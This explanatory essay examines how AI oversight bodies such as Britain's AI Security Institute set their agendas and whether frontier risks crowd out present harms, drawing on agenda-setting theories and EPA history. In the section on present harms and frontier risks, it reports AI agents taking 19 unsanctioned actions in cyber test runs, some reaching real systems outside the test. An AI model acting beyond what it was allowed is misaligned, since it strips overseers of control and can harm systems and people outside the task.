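# How AI Oversight Bodies Set Their Agendas and Which Risks Get Crowded Out

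## What it means for an oversight body to set an agenda

Many governments now have public bodies that test, monitor or regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these oversight bodies can fine a company or order it to change a product, while others can only study AI systems and give advice. The risks they could work on range from discrimination by automated decisions and sexual deepfakes to AI help with biological weapons, and no body has enough people to work on all of them. A body's agenda is the set of problems it does work on, whether or not anyone deliberately chose them. Its managers pick some of these problems, and others come from ministers, statutes, complaints and news events.

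Two claims about these agendas recur in debates over AI policy. The first is that attention to some AI risks takes attention away from others. This became a public dispute in 2023, when critics said that warnings about extreme risks distracted from harms already under way. The second is that early choices are hard to reverse, which is usually called lock-in. Once a body has hired specialists in one problem and built tools for it, switching to a different problem is harder than it would have been at the start, even if the reasons for the original choice no longer apply. Neither claim is easy to test without first deciding what an agenda is, where to look for one, and what would count as one risk displacing another.

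### Regulators and safety institutes

The law a regulator enforces determines much of its work. Europe's national data protection authorities, for example, enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which covers AI systems that process personal data. The GDPR obliges them to handle every complaint they receive. In the law's first year, the Austrian authority received more than 1,600 complaints and investigated each one, according to *GDPR at One*, a review by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It opened another 143 investigations on its own initiative, so more than nine in ten of its investigations began with an outside complaint.

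A safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, usually without legal powers. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed a few months later. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as small technical bodies that concentrate on the most capable models and have no general responsibility for AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) states that the British institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) is not a regulator and will not be responsible for any decision to release a model.

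An institute has no caseload of complaints to work through, so its staff can choose most of their research. They choose within the institute's remit, the tasks that ministers or a statute formally give it. Ministers can add to that remit. For instance, a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website announced that the British institute would start a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

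The institutes have no right to see the models. The British institute's testing is a voluntary collaboration with developers and had covered more than 30 models at the time of *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament. The institute's researchers get no information about how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). American companies can withdraw from their testing agreements at any time, and no statute requires a test before release, the technology news site The Next Web reported in 2026. These limits on access shape the agenda even if no company ever asks an institute to drop a topic. If a developer withholds its training data, for example, government researchers cannot study questions that depend on it.

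Pressure to change the arrangement has grown in Britain. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, has proposed a regulator that could compel access to models. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory access among the gaps in British AI rules. The minister has defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

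The European Union's AI Office belongs to both types. It enforces the EU's AI Act and can demand information from developers and penalise them, while its safety unit does much the same work as an institute. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) points out that the Office has legal guarantees of access to models that its counterparts often lack.

### Where an agenda can be observed

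An oversight body's agenda shows in its remit, staff, budget, publications and enforcement. The British institute is a convenient example, partly because these suggest different priorities.

The remit of the UK's AI Security Institute has come in several versions. In 2023 the department named four areas for early testing: capabilities useful to attackers, effects on society such as bias and loss of privacy, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of human control. The institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK dates to May 2025 in *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), lists six: cyber misuse, dual-use science (scientific skill that could also serve an attacker), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI influence over people. The institute says it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm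 or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes markedly worse, and whose solutions a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver. A grave harm that a university or an existing regulator could tackle equally well would score badly on the last criterion.

A list of six topics doesn't show how many people work on each. Staff numbers by team are a better guide when a body publishes them, but the AI Security Institute gives only a total of more than 100 technical staff. Job adverts can give some of the missing detail. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the criminal misuse team was growing, based on an advert for its leader. Even a full breakdown would leave out partners' work, and the institute does some of its cyber research with the National Cyber Security Centre.

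Budgets are useful for comparing oversight bodies. The British institute has £66 million a year, while its American counterpart will get about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times. Budgets are less useful for comparing how a single body ranks different risks, because some tests cost more than others. The British institute has tested models' willingness to help criminals by giving them a large set of written questions and having another model grade the replies. For cyberattack, it plans to use simulated company networks, which presumably cost much more to build and run. A larger cyber budget therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the institute ranks that risk higher.

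Publications are the easiest evidence of a body's agenda to count, but they can be badly misleading when the body keeps some of its work secret. The institute acknowledges that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims, and its research agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science. Ranking the institute's priorities by pages of text would put that subject near the bottom. Yet its testers have gotten AI systems to give instructions for chemical and biological weapons, and the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

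Enforcement is evidence of a body's agenda only if the body has enforcement powers, and most safety institutes don't. A regulator's enforcement includes orders and warnings as well as fines, so counting only fines can miss most of it. Austria's data protection authority completed more than 50 enforcement actions in the GDPR's first year, and 11 of them ended in fines.

The traces also change at different speeds. A minister can rewrite a remit in an afternoon, but recruitment takes months, and a research paper may describe work that began a year or two earlier. After a change of direction, the remit and the publications will not match for a while, even if no one is trying to mislead. If the mismatch lasts, staff and money are probably the better guide to what a body is actually doing.

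### Present harms and frontier risks

People who argue about displacement usually sort AI risks into two groups. Present harms, such as discrimination, fraud and sexual deepfakes, are already documented at scale. Frontier risks are severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control. In the foreword to the institute's founding paper in 2023, the British government similarly distinguished risks that already harmed people from others whose existence was "more contentious and polarising".

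The line between present harms and frontier risks moves. In the 2023 paper, help for cybercriminals was a capability to test for in case it became dangerous. By July 2025, UKTN reported that automated tools had made attackers far more dangerous through phishing, malicious code and the manipulation of victims. AI-enabled cyberattacks are now a present harm, but they also remain a frontier risk because the worst attacks would come from models more capable than those most criminals use. In spring 2026, the British institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours.

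Loss of control may be making the same shift. eWeek reported that the British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in 122 cyber test runs in July 2026, and that some agents reached real systems outside the test. The institute identified no resulting real-world harm.

Other risks belong to both groups. The 2023 paper lists persuasion under both capabilities useful to attackers and effects on society. The same institute that tests for weapons knowledge has also been looking for ways to combat child sexual abuse material, a harm that is already happening. A list of team names therefore doesn't show the balance between the two groups. A growing cyber team might be responding to current crimes or preparing for much worse ones, and quite possibly both.

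Concentration of power fits neither group well. A risk of this sort can be missing from every agenda even if no other risk has crowded it out. The ministerial foreword of 2023 warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", but the four areas for early testing did not include it. One likely reason is that testers can ask a model for a pathogen recipe and grade the reply, but they cannot find out whether three companies have too much influence over a government by questioning a model. Regulators also don't receive complaints about the problem from identifiable victims, so a regulator that works through its caseload may never encounter it.

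### Crowding out

Crowding out means that a risk gets less attention or money *because* another risk gets more. Identifying it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe directly.

Suppose an institute has 20 staff, 6 of whom work on bias. Ministers become alarmed about weapons and cyberattacks, and the institute grows to 100 staff, with 10 working on bias. The bias team's share of the staff has fallen from 30% to 10%, which is a relative loss, but in absolute terms the team has gained four people and can do more than before. Because shares always add up to 100%, a fast-growing team reduces other teams' shares even when it takes nothing from them.

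Whether the frontier work crowded out the bias work depends on how large the bias team would have been without it, and the figures are consistent with at least three answers.

| Without the alarm about weapons and cyberattack | Bias team in that case | Effect of the alarm on the bias team |
|---|---|---|
| No new money comes, and the institute stays at 20 | 6 | Gain of 4 |
| Managers had already settled on a bias team of 10 | 10 | None |
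| The same money comes for general use, and the old proportions hold | 30 | Loss of 20 |

In the last row, crowding out is severe even though the team grew. To tell the rows apart, an observer needs to know whether the new posts could have gone to bias and whether managers gave them to weapons and cyber work instead. A staffing plan with 30 bias posts, followed by a memo reassigning 20 of them, would be evidence of crowding out. A grant that the treasury had restricted to national security would be evidence against it, because the bias team was never eligible for that money.

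A common cause is also possible. A minister who thinks bias is not the state's concern might shrink the bias team and expand the security team in the same week. The bias team would have shrunk even if the security team had not grown, so the security team's growth did not cause the cut.

Data protection authorities are a real example of this mechanism. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights' *GDPR in practice* (2024) draws on 70 interviews with staff at the authorities in all 27 member states. Many authorities were short of money and staff, and had to put complaints ahead of their other legal tasks, such as advising on draft laws and informing the public. Some interviewees said their authority could not open its own investigations into risky uses of data. Because the law requires authorities to handle complaints and staff numbers are limited, time spent on a minor complaint is taken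 from other work. This is much closer to crowding out than a falling share would be. However, the evidence comes from officials who would like bigger budgets, and it concerns one task displacing another. Whether one AI risk displaces another in the same way remains open.

### The argument over the meaning of "AI safety"

A risk can also be left off an agenda before the body assigns staff, if the body defines its subject in a way that excludes that risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this happens when people define AI safety as preventing catastrophes from future systems. The two philosophers ask which definition would serve best, and they propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI.

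In their main argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm of any kind they are likely to prevent, and chooses experts to advise politicians on the same basis. The second does the same but favours only work that uses engineering methods, which puts theoretical and social research at a disadvantage. The third counts only catastrophic harm from future systems, so a project on bias is marked down before anyone has weighed its merits, and specialists in bias are left out of political discussions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think even work on catastrophes would suffer. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from, so people who understand one problem can help with the other.

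One objection to the broad definition is that catastrophic risks would get less attention. Proponents of the definition reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority. It would still rank first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not.

This is a good argument against using a definition in place of a judgement. It is weaker as a guide to what a public body should do next, because ranking risks by merit requires a way to compare a thousand unfair loan refusals with a small chance of an epidemic, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not provide one. They also do not measure how much research or advice the narrow definition has excluded.

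They are also writing about a whole field, and what is bad for a field may be sensible for one organisation in it. Araujo and colleagues argue for a narrow body. They say that AI is used in every sector, and that the agencies that already oversee hospitals or banks are better placed to deal with it there. They also say that the most advanced models change so fast that keeping up with them needs a small, specialised team, which broad duties would slow down. British ministers divide the work this way. In *Artificial Intelligence*, another written answer, Narayan (2026) said that regulators should deal with nearly all AI where people use it, and that the institute's role is to build evidence about risks.

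The disagreement is then about whether another body covers the risks that the narrow body leaves out. If an equality regulator has the money and skill to pursue discriminatory software, bias stays on the government's agenda even though the institute omits it. The experience of the data protection authorities is a reason to doubt that other regulators can cover these risks, since a regulator can have a legal duty and no staff to carry it out. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes publish their priorities in order, the criteria behind that order, and the areas they intend to take up next. The British institute has published criteria, but its research agenda does not rank its six domains.

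A division of labour is also a weaker answer to the point about experts, because ministers who want advice on AI in general will tend to ask the people they already employ to think about it. In May 2026, for example, the British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the prime minister on AI.

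## Theories of how public bodies choose which problems to work on

Political scientists' best-known theories of how governments choose which problems to work on date from between 1962 and 2005 and draw mostly on American politics. None is about AI, but each describes a mechanism, so each implies that some patterns should appear in an oversight body's record and others should not.

### Policy windows

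The American political scientist John Kingdon studied why some subjects rise on government agendas while officials neglect others. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study guide to his 1984 book. He concluded that three streams run through a political system at the same time. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often because of a major event or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, some of them years before anyone connects them to a problem. The politics stream includes elections, changes of minister and shifts in the public mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which problems, solutions and decision makers exist independently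 and combine unpredictably.

According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), a policy window opens when the three streams meet: people are paying close attention to the problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so most windows close unused.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records, and the public is angry for a month. A ministry can't design a testing programme in that time, so it looks at what specialists already have. If a university team has a working test for hacking by AI agents, and nobody has a workable scheme for compensating patients, the government is likely to set up a cyber team, even if most of the anger is about compensation. The choice also depends on how officials describe the event. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis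 note that Kingdon's framework is meant for problems that people can think about in more than one way. The break-in could count as a computer crime, as careless purchasing by the hospital or as an early case of loss of control, and each description suits a different ready-made solution.

Kingdon's theory is hard to test in hindsight, because a historian who already knows which policy passed can nearly always find a window that explains it. A fairer test would start before a scandal, with a list of the proposals then in circulation. If an AI body's new work after the scandal closely resembles something on the list, that would support the theory. It would count against the theory if officials regularly invented their response afterwards, or if a scandal, a ready proposal and a willing minister often coincided without result.

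### The issue-attention cycle

Kingdon's windows close quickly, but he was not mainly trying to explain why the public loses interest. Anthony Downs had offered an explanation in a 1972 article about the environment, "Up and Down with Ecology". *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages:

1. The problem exists, but the public pays it little attention.
2. People discover it with alarm and are eager to solve it.
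3. They find out how much a real improvement would cost.
4. Their interest slowly fades.
5. Attention has moved on to other problems.

The third stage drives the decline. People first believe that a determined government can fix the problem soon, and then they learn what they would have to give up to fix it. For an AI body, the theory predicts that public concern about a risk will fall some time after a burst of alarm, even if incidents continue at the same rate.

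The 1985 study tested whether government activity follows such a cycle by tracking changes in US federal organisations. Activity did rise and fall, and it peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. If that holds for AI, governments will tend to found new bodies when enthusiasm is high and few people have thought about the costs. Their staff will then do much of their work in the fourth and fifth stages, when ministers have less reason to protect the budget.

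Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of surveys on Downs's own example, the environment. It found that people had largely stopped naming pollution when asked for the biggest problems, though support for environmental protection lasted. "Attention" can therefore fall if it means what people mention unprompted, even while what they will support when asked holds steady. A fall in unprompted mentions of AI would fit Downs's cycle, but it would be poor evidence that voters had stopped wanting an AI regulator.

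### Availability cascades

Downs starts from the alarmed discovery and says less about how alarm spreads. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, try to explain the spread by combining the availability heuristic with two social processes. The availability heuristic is people's tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example. When many people talk about a risk, examples come to mind more easily, so the risk seems more likely, and people talk about it more.

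One of the social processes is an informational cascade, in which people who know little rely on what others appear to believe. This can be rational and still lead a group to the wrong conclusion. Suppose 100 officials each privately look at some evidence about a new risk, and each one's evidence points the right way two times in three. They speak in turn, and the first two call the risk serious. The third has evidence that it is minor, but two opinions outweigh one, so the third also calls it serious. Every later official is in the same position. If the risk is minor, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two officials are both wrong, in which case all 100 will call it serious and a minister who hears them agree will have learned only what the first two knew.

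The second process is a reputational cascade, in which people say what they think will earn approval, whatever they privately believe. An official who doubts that a chatbot caused a teenager's death may keep quiet for fear of looking callous, and the silence makes the accepted view look more widely shared than it is. Kuran and Sunstein think the two processes usually reinforce each other, and that a salient event generally triggers them. They also describe "availability entrepreneurs", people in government, the media, charities or companies who try to start a cascade to help their cause. For example, businesses that want to limit lawsuits publicise enormous damages awards, and environmental groups publicise apparent disasters.

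A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein accept that these campaigns often help society by forcing a debate on a neglected problem, but they regard their main cases as costly mistakes, including the alarms over buried chemical waste at Love Canal and over Alar, a chemical used on apples. They want to insulate civil servants from sudden public demands, and propose peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public database of scientific information about risks.

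These remedies assume that experts can say which fears are mistaken. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that disputes about risk are partly disputes about cultural values, which an expert's calculation can hide but not settle. They concede that hiding these disputes may help by keeping a divisive kind of politics out of the law, but they would still prefer procedures that are rational and respect people's differing outlooks. The objection has some force for AI, since someone can worry more about unfair hiring software than about a remote catastrophe without misjudging any probability.

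Kuran and Sunstein's mechanism can be tested. If warnings about an AI risk multiply while the number of independent measurements stays the same, and most of the warnings cite the same two experiments, that looks like a cascade. If new laboratories keep finding the same danger with their own methods, learning better explains the growing concern. Both would produce a sudden rise in the number of documents, so that rise alone can't be used to distinguish them.

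### Non-decisions

The theories so far concern problems that reach the agenda, but Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people also exercise power by keeping problems off it. They were criticizing the pluralists, who studied power by observing who won when a city or government made an open decision. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the powerful may never need to win an open dispute if they can confine decisions to "safe" issues, either through a community's values and myths or through its political institutions and procedures. Political scientists call the result a non-decision.

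Subjects often stay off the agenda without anyone ordering it, because the weaker side expects the stronger side to object and doesn't raise them. For example, researchers at a safety institute with no right to see companies' models might want to study whether the companies trained them on private medical records. If the researchers expect the companies to refuse, and perhaps to withdraw from other testing too, they may never write the proposal. An outsider reading the institute's files would then find no trace of a dispute.

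That lack of evidence was the main objection. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, recounts that pluralist critics thought nobody could evaluate such claims systematically. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) adds a second objection, that the concept mixes covert control with a general bias in a society's rules and values. A minister who strikes "concentration of power" from a draft remit is exercising covert control. An institute whose only method is to put questions to a model will also leave that risk out, but because of its method. Publishing the minister's edits might help with the first kind of omission but would not help with the second.

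Neither complaint makes the theory useless, but a long list of missing topics is weak evidence for it, since some may be missing because nobody thought of them. Draft remits, rejected research proposals and interviews with former staff would be better evidence. So would comparing risks that are about equally grave and equally easy to study, but differ in how much trouble investigating them would cause companies or ministers. If oversight bodies consistently leave out the more troublesome ones, non-decisions are a good explanation.

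### Punctuated equilibrium

Even without powerful opponents, officials cannot attend to everything, and Jones and Baumgartner (2005) build their theory in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* on this limit. They argue that governments seldom lack information, because interest groups, think tanks and agencies compete to supply it, but that officials have too little attention to use it all. Officials therefore tend to rely on one or two indicators and ignore the rest until they no longer can. For instance, there was plenty of information about problems in Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison before 2004, but policymakers treated the matter as irrelevant until newspapers and broadcasters published photographs of the abuse.

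The older view, called incrementalism, was that this year's policy is last year's plus a small adjustment. Jones and Baumgartner accept that this describes most years, but they add that whatever officials ignore accumulates and eventually forces a large correction. Their theory, which they first set out in 1993, is called punctuated equilibrium because it describes long periods of stability interrupted by occasional large changes.

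Suppose the pressure on an oversight body to deal with some risk rises by one unit a year, and the body responds only when the pressure reaches a threshold of four units. The response then reduces the pressure to zero.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Outside conditions change at a steady rate throughout, yet the body does nothing for three years and then makes a large move in the fourth. A body with no threshold would have responded by one unit every year, and after eight years both would have done eight units of work. An observer who saw only year four might look for a dramatic event that year, although none occurred.

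In real life, pressure on governments arrives unevenly. Jones and Baumgartner's computer simulation represents this with a random signal each period, and most signals are small. While the accumulated signal is below a threshold, the simulated government responds weakly or not at all, and the unanswered part carries over to the next period. Later signals can cancel it, as when a scandal fades. Once the total passes the threshold, the government responds in full. They ran the simulation for a million periods and counted how often changes of each size occurred.

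If a government responded in proportion to many separate causes, a graph of those counts would form a bell curve. The threshold turns many moderate responses into tiny ones, which form a tall, sharp peak near zero. It also lets pressure build until it causes an occasional big response, so extreme changes are more common than in a bell curve with the same spread, a pattern statisticians call fat tails.

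The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve. It is the average of the fourth power of each change's distance from the mean change, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives rare extremes much more weight. In the table above, kurtosis is only 2.3, because a jump every fourth year is too common to make a fat tail. With a threshold of 20 units, the body would jump once in 20 years and the kurtosis would be 18. In the simulation, too, more friction meant higher kurtosis, and with no friction it stayed at 3.

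Limited attention can produce a pattern of many small policy changes and a few very large ones, even without a threshold for action. Jones and Baumgartner simulated an official who watches five indicators of a problem, none of which follows a bell curve. When the official weighted all five equally, the decisions came close to a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 2.94. When one indicator got 80% of the weight and the others 5% each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. On this account, an AI oversight body that judges danger almost entirely by one benchmark should change course more abruptly than one that gives similar weight to several measures.

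Actual budgets have the predicted shape. Jones and Baumgartner pooled the yearly percentage changes, after inflation, in categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. Most changes were close to the typical growth of about 4% a year, but very large changes were far more common than a bell curve would predict. Slides by Baumgartner put the kurtosis of US budget changes at 66 for defence and 40 for domestic spending. The real distribution had an even sharper peak and fatter tails than the simulated one Jones and Baumgartner compared it with, so a threshold alone did not explain it. They think the missing element is positive feedback, including cascades, in which a large change attracts support for a still larger one.

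Fat tails show that governments respond out of proportion to events, but they are weaker evidence about why. Baumgartner (2009) tests the cause more specifically and finds that, within each country studied, institutions that made decisions harder to reach had higher kurtosis, as one would expect if friction causes the jumps. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a debate over whether L-kurtosis, a variant that is more reliable in small samples, captures what the theory is about. Fatke, in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warns that L-kurtosis can identify heavy tails without clearly indicating which mathematical curve fits them best.

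A safety institute founded in 2023 has had too few annual budgets for any of these statistics to work. A more practical test is to check whether, before each big change, evidence of a risk had been accumulating for some time while the body did little about it, as punctuated equilibrium predicts. The theory also predicts smaller jumps at an institute whose director can reassign researchers than at a regulator that needs a new statute to change its work.

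The theory also suggests how one risk could crowd out another. Jones and Baumgartner say that leaders deal with policy topics more or less one at a time, and give too much attention to one while all the others are changing. If so, ministers who are alarmed about cyberattacks have less time for bias. The bias team may still keep its staff and money, because these depend on budgets and rules as well as on ministers' time.

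### Increasing returns and lock-in

The theory of increasing returns explains stability by the growing advantage of staying on the same course, rather than by officials' failure to respond, as punctuated equilibrium does. The theory comes from economics. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Chance events early on can give one technology a lead, which then attracts more users. The economy can become locked in to a technology that is not necessarily the best one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to change this. Pierson extended the argument to politics.

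Pierson illustrates path dependence with a Pólya urn. A large urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After a second red draw, the urn holds three red balls and one black, and the chance is 3/4. A run of black draws could still reverse the red majority. But if someone repeated the experiment many times from this point, after just two chance draws, red would keep its majority in the long run in about seven cases out of eight.

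Later draws matter much less. The first draw moves red's share from 50% to 67%, whereas a single draw from an urn of 100 balls moves it by less than one percentage point. The share therefore settles down, but at a level nobody could have predicted, because an urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to end at any proportion, from almost no red balls to almost all red. With repeated tosses of a fair coin, by contrast, the effect of early luck fades and the share of heads approaches one half.

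When an oversight body chooses a problem to work on, that choice can make it more likely to choose the same problem again. A body that hires ten experts in cyberattack gets better at cyber work, and those experts will notice cyber problems, propose cyber projects and perhaps interview the next recruits. Once a body has paid for a simulated company network, its next cyber test costs less than the first test of something else. Partners add another reason to continue, because a police unit or intelligence agency that has arranged its own work around the body's results would lose something if the body moved on. Outsiders also adapt to what they expect the body to do, for example when students train in the subject they think it will be hiring for.

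Legal duties are usually harder to reverse than staffing decisions. Pierson emphasises that political institutions bind people who disagree with them, and that decision rules usually favour the status quo. A manager can move a specialist to another team, but repealing a duty normally takes a legislature. A single clause in a statute may therefore shape a body's agenda from its first day as strongly as many smaller decisions made over time.

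A large enough outside shock can still undo an early lead, but the shock needed grows as the urn fills. Suppose an urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black, and somebody adds 100 black ones. Red falls from 75% to 37.5%, and the next draw is now more likely to be black. The institutional equivalent might be a new government funding a large team on a neglected risk after a disaster. If the same 100 black balls had arrived after the first two draws, when the urn held three red and one black, red would have fallen to about 3%. In an urn of 7,500 red and 2,500 black, they would barely have changed the proportions.

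In the urn model, the chance of drawing red equals red's share, so the urn usually settles on a mixture. Pierson suspects that many social processes instead have only two stable outcomes, such as one side or the other taking nearly everything. An AI oversight body could keep a stable 70:30 split between two risks or gradually drop the one with the smaller share.

Economists have questioned how often lock-in does real damage. As Pierson reports, Liebowitz and Margolis argued in 1995 that markets normally prevent such avoidable mistakes, because investors can profit by backing the option that is better in the long run. Pierson replies that, whatever its merits for markets, the argument applies poorly to politics, because public bodies rarely have competitors that could take their customers, politicians have short time horizons, and it is hard to tell whether a policy has failed. All three problems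 apply to a safety institute. The last may apply most strongly, because an institute that tests for catastrophes may have no catastrophes by which to judge its work.

Pierson's historical evidence is suggestive but not decisive. He cites Theda Skocpol's research on large American voluntary associations, defined as those that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. But the list includes only groups that had already succeeded, so it omits any that failed early. An organisation can also survive for a century while changing what it works on, as an AI body might.

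Persistence alone does not prove lock-in. Page (2006) notes in *Path Dependence* that people now apply the idea to almost any process in which they can find or claim increasing returns. A cyber team may still exist after ten years because cyberattacks are still dangerous. To show lock-in, a researcher would need to find a body that continues its old work after the reasons for it have weakened, and signs that its earlier investments make switching difficult. Some investments may have this effect only briefly. AI models change so fast that a test tool might be obsolete within two years, and the body would then have to pay for a new one whichever risk it chose. Legal duties don't become obsolete in this way, so they are more likely to cause lasting lock-in.

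### When neglect makes change more or less likely

Punctuated equilibrium and lock-in both predict long periods of little change, so a stable agenda doesn't favor either theory. They differ on whether change becomes more or less likely as the stability continues. On Jones and Baumgartner's account, ignored problems build up pressure, so a body that has neglected a risk for ten years is more likely to make a big change than one that has neglected it for two. If increasing returns dominate, as lock-in assumes, the body with the longer neglect is less likely to change because it has more specialists, tools and duties tied to its existing work.

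Both processes can operate at once. Suppose pressure again rises by one unit a year from zero and the threshold starts at four, but each year's investment in existing work raises the threshold by half a unit. The pressure then reaches the threshold in year eight instead of year four. If the threshold rises by a full unit a year, the pressure never reaches it. To find out which case an AI body resembles, a researcher would need to compare the size of the shocks that changed its agenda when it was new with the size of those that changed it later, and also look at the shocks that failed to change it.

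| Theory | What to expect at a new AI body | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy windows | After a scandal, it adopts proposals that specialists had ready beforehand | It regularly designs its responses from scratch |
| Issue-attention cycle | Public interest in its subject falls as the costs become clear, even if the risk doesn't | Interest rises and falls with the measured size of the risk |
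| Availability cascades | It moves towards much-discussed risks without new independent evidence | New independent evidence comes before the discussion |
| Non-decisions | It leaves out risks whose study would trouble companies or ministers | It takes up such risks as often as equally grave, equally testable ones |
| Punctuated equilibrium | The longer it neglects a growing risk, the likelier a large jump becomes | It adjusts in proportion each year, or neglect continues however much pressure builds |
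| Lock-in | The longer it invests in its first subjects, the larger the shock needed to move it | Later shocks move it as easily as early ones of the same size |

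## What older regulators show about early priorities

AI safety institutes are too new to show whether their first priorities will last, but some American regulators are more than 50 years old. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept working mainly on the problems its statutes named, even after its own experts ranked other risks higher. The federal auto safety agency, by contrast, largely abandoned its main task within about 20 years.

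### The EPA ranks its own problems

In 1986 and 1987, about 75 career managers and experts at the EPA compared the risks from environmental problems the agency might work on, and reported their findings in *Unfinished Business* (1987). Richard Morgenstern, who directed the agency's policy analysis office, described the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987).

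The experts split the field into 31 problems, mostly following existing programmes and laws. Over about nine months, four groups each ranked the problems on one type of risk: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials. They did not combine the four rankings. No problem ranked high on all four or low on all four, so any overall order would have depended on how much weight someone gave to each kind of harm.

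The experts had to rely on judgement more than they had expected. For example, they had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, which together posed a moderately high risk to health. They had little or no data on hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals that might have belonged in the same category. The 30 could have been the worst, if the EPA had studied the worst ones first, or they could have been a small part of the problem.

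Morgenstern compares the results with the agency's own effort and with national polls.

| Problem | Experts' view of the risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Pesticides | High | Low | Medium |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
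| Accidental chemical releases | High | Low | High |

Overall, the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' rankings, though the agency did little about accidents at chemical plants, which worried the public.

A mismatch between risk and effort doesn't prove the effort was misplaced. The experts ranked the risk that remained after existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the EPA was already controlling it well. Morgenstern thinks this was true of industrial pollution in rivers, where the risk might return if the agency stopped work. He doesn't think it explains the low ranking of hazardous waste, where the risk seemed low even without much past effort. The rankings could therefore help the agency decide where to add staff, but they were a poor guide to where it could safely cut staff.

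The table isn't evidence of crowding out either, because the EPA had no clear legal authority over indoor air pollution and a smaller waste programme might have done nothing for it. Morgenstern's account of the agency's budgeting is more useful. Officials argued over whether each programme should get slightly more or slightly less, and seldom examined the bulk of its spending or compared it with another programme. An established programme had employees to defend it and years of monitoring data to justify its next request. A new problem looked uncertain, partly because nobody had paid to measure it. This is much like the increasing returns that Pierson describes. Morgenstern was not a neutral observer, though, because he wanted the EPA to have more say over its own priorities.

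### Objections to ranking by experts

In 1989 the EPA's new head, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the 1987 study. The board responded with *Reducing Risk* (1990), the work of 39 scientists, engineers and managers. They called the EPA "reactive" because it carried out laws that Congress passed in response to public complaints. They recommended that the agency take damage to ecosystems as seriously as damage to human health, and use whatever discretion it had to direct money to the most serious risks.

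The board also wanted the EPA to look for the greatest opportunities to *reduce* risk, which is different from looking for the greatest risks. By design, the 1987 study left out how easy each risk would be to control. Morgenstern admits that this made the project less threatening to participants, because nobody could turn the results directly into a list of programmes to cut.

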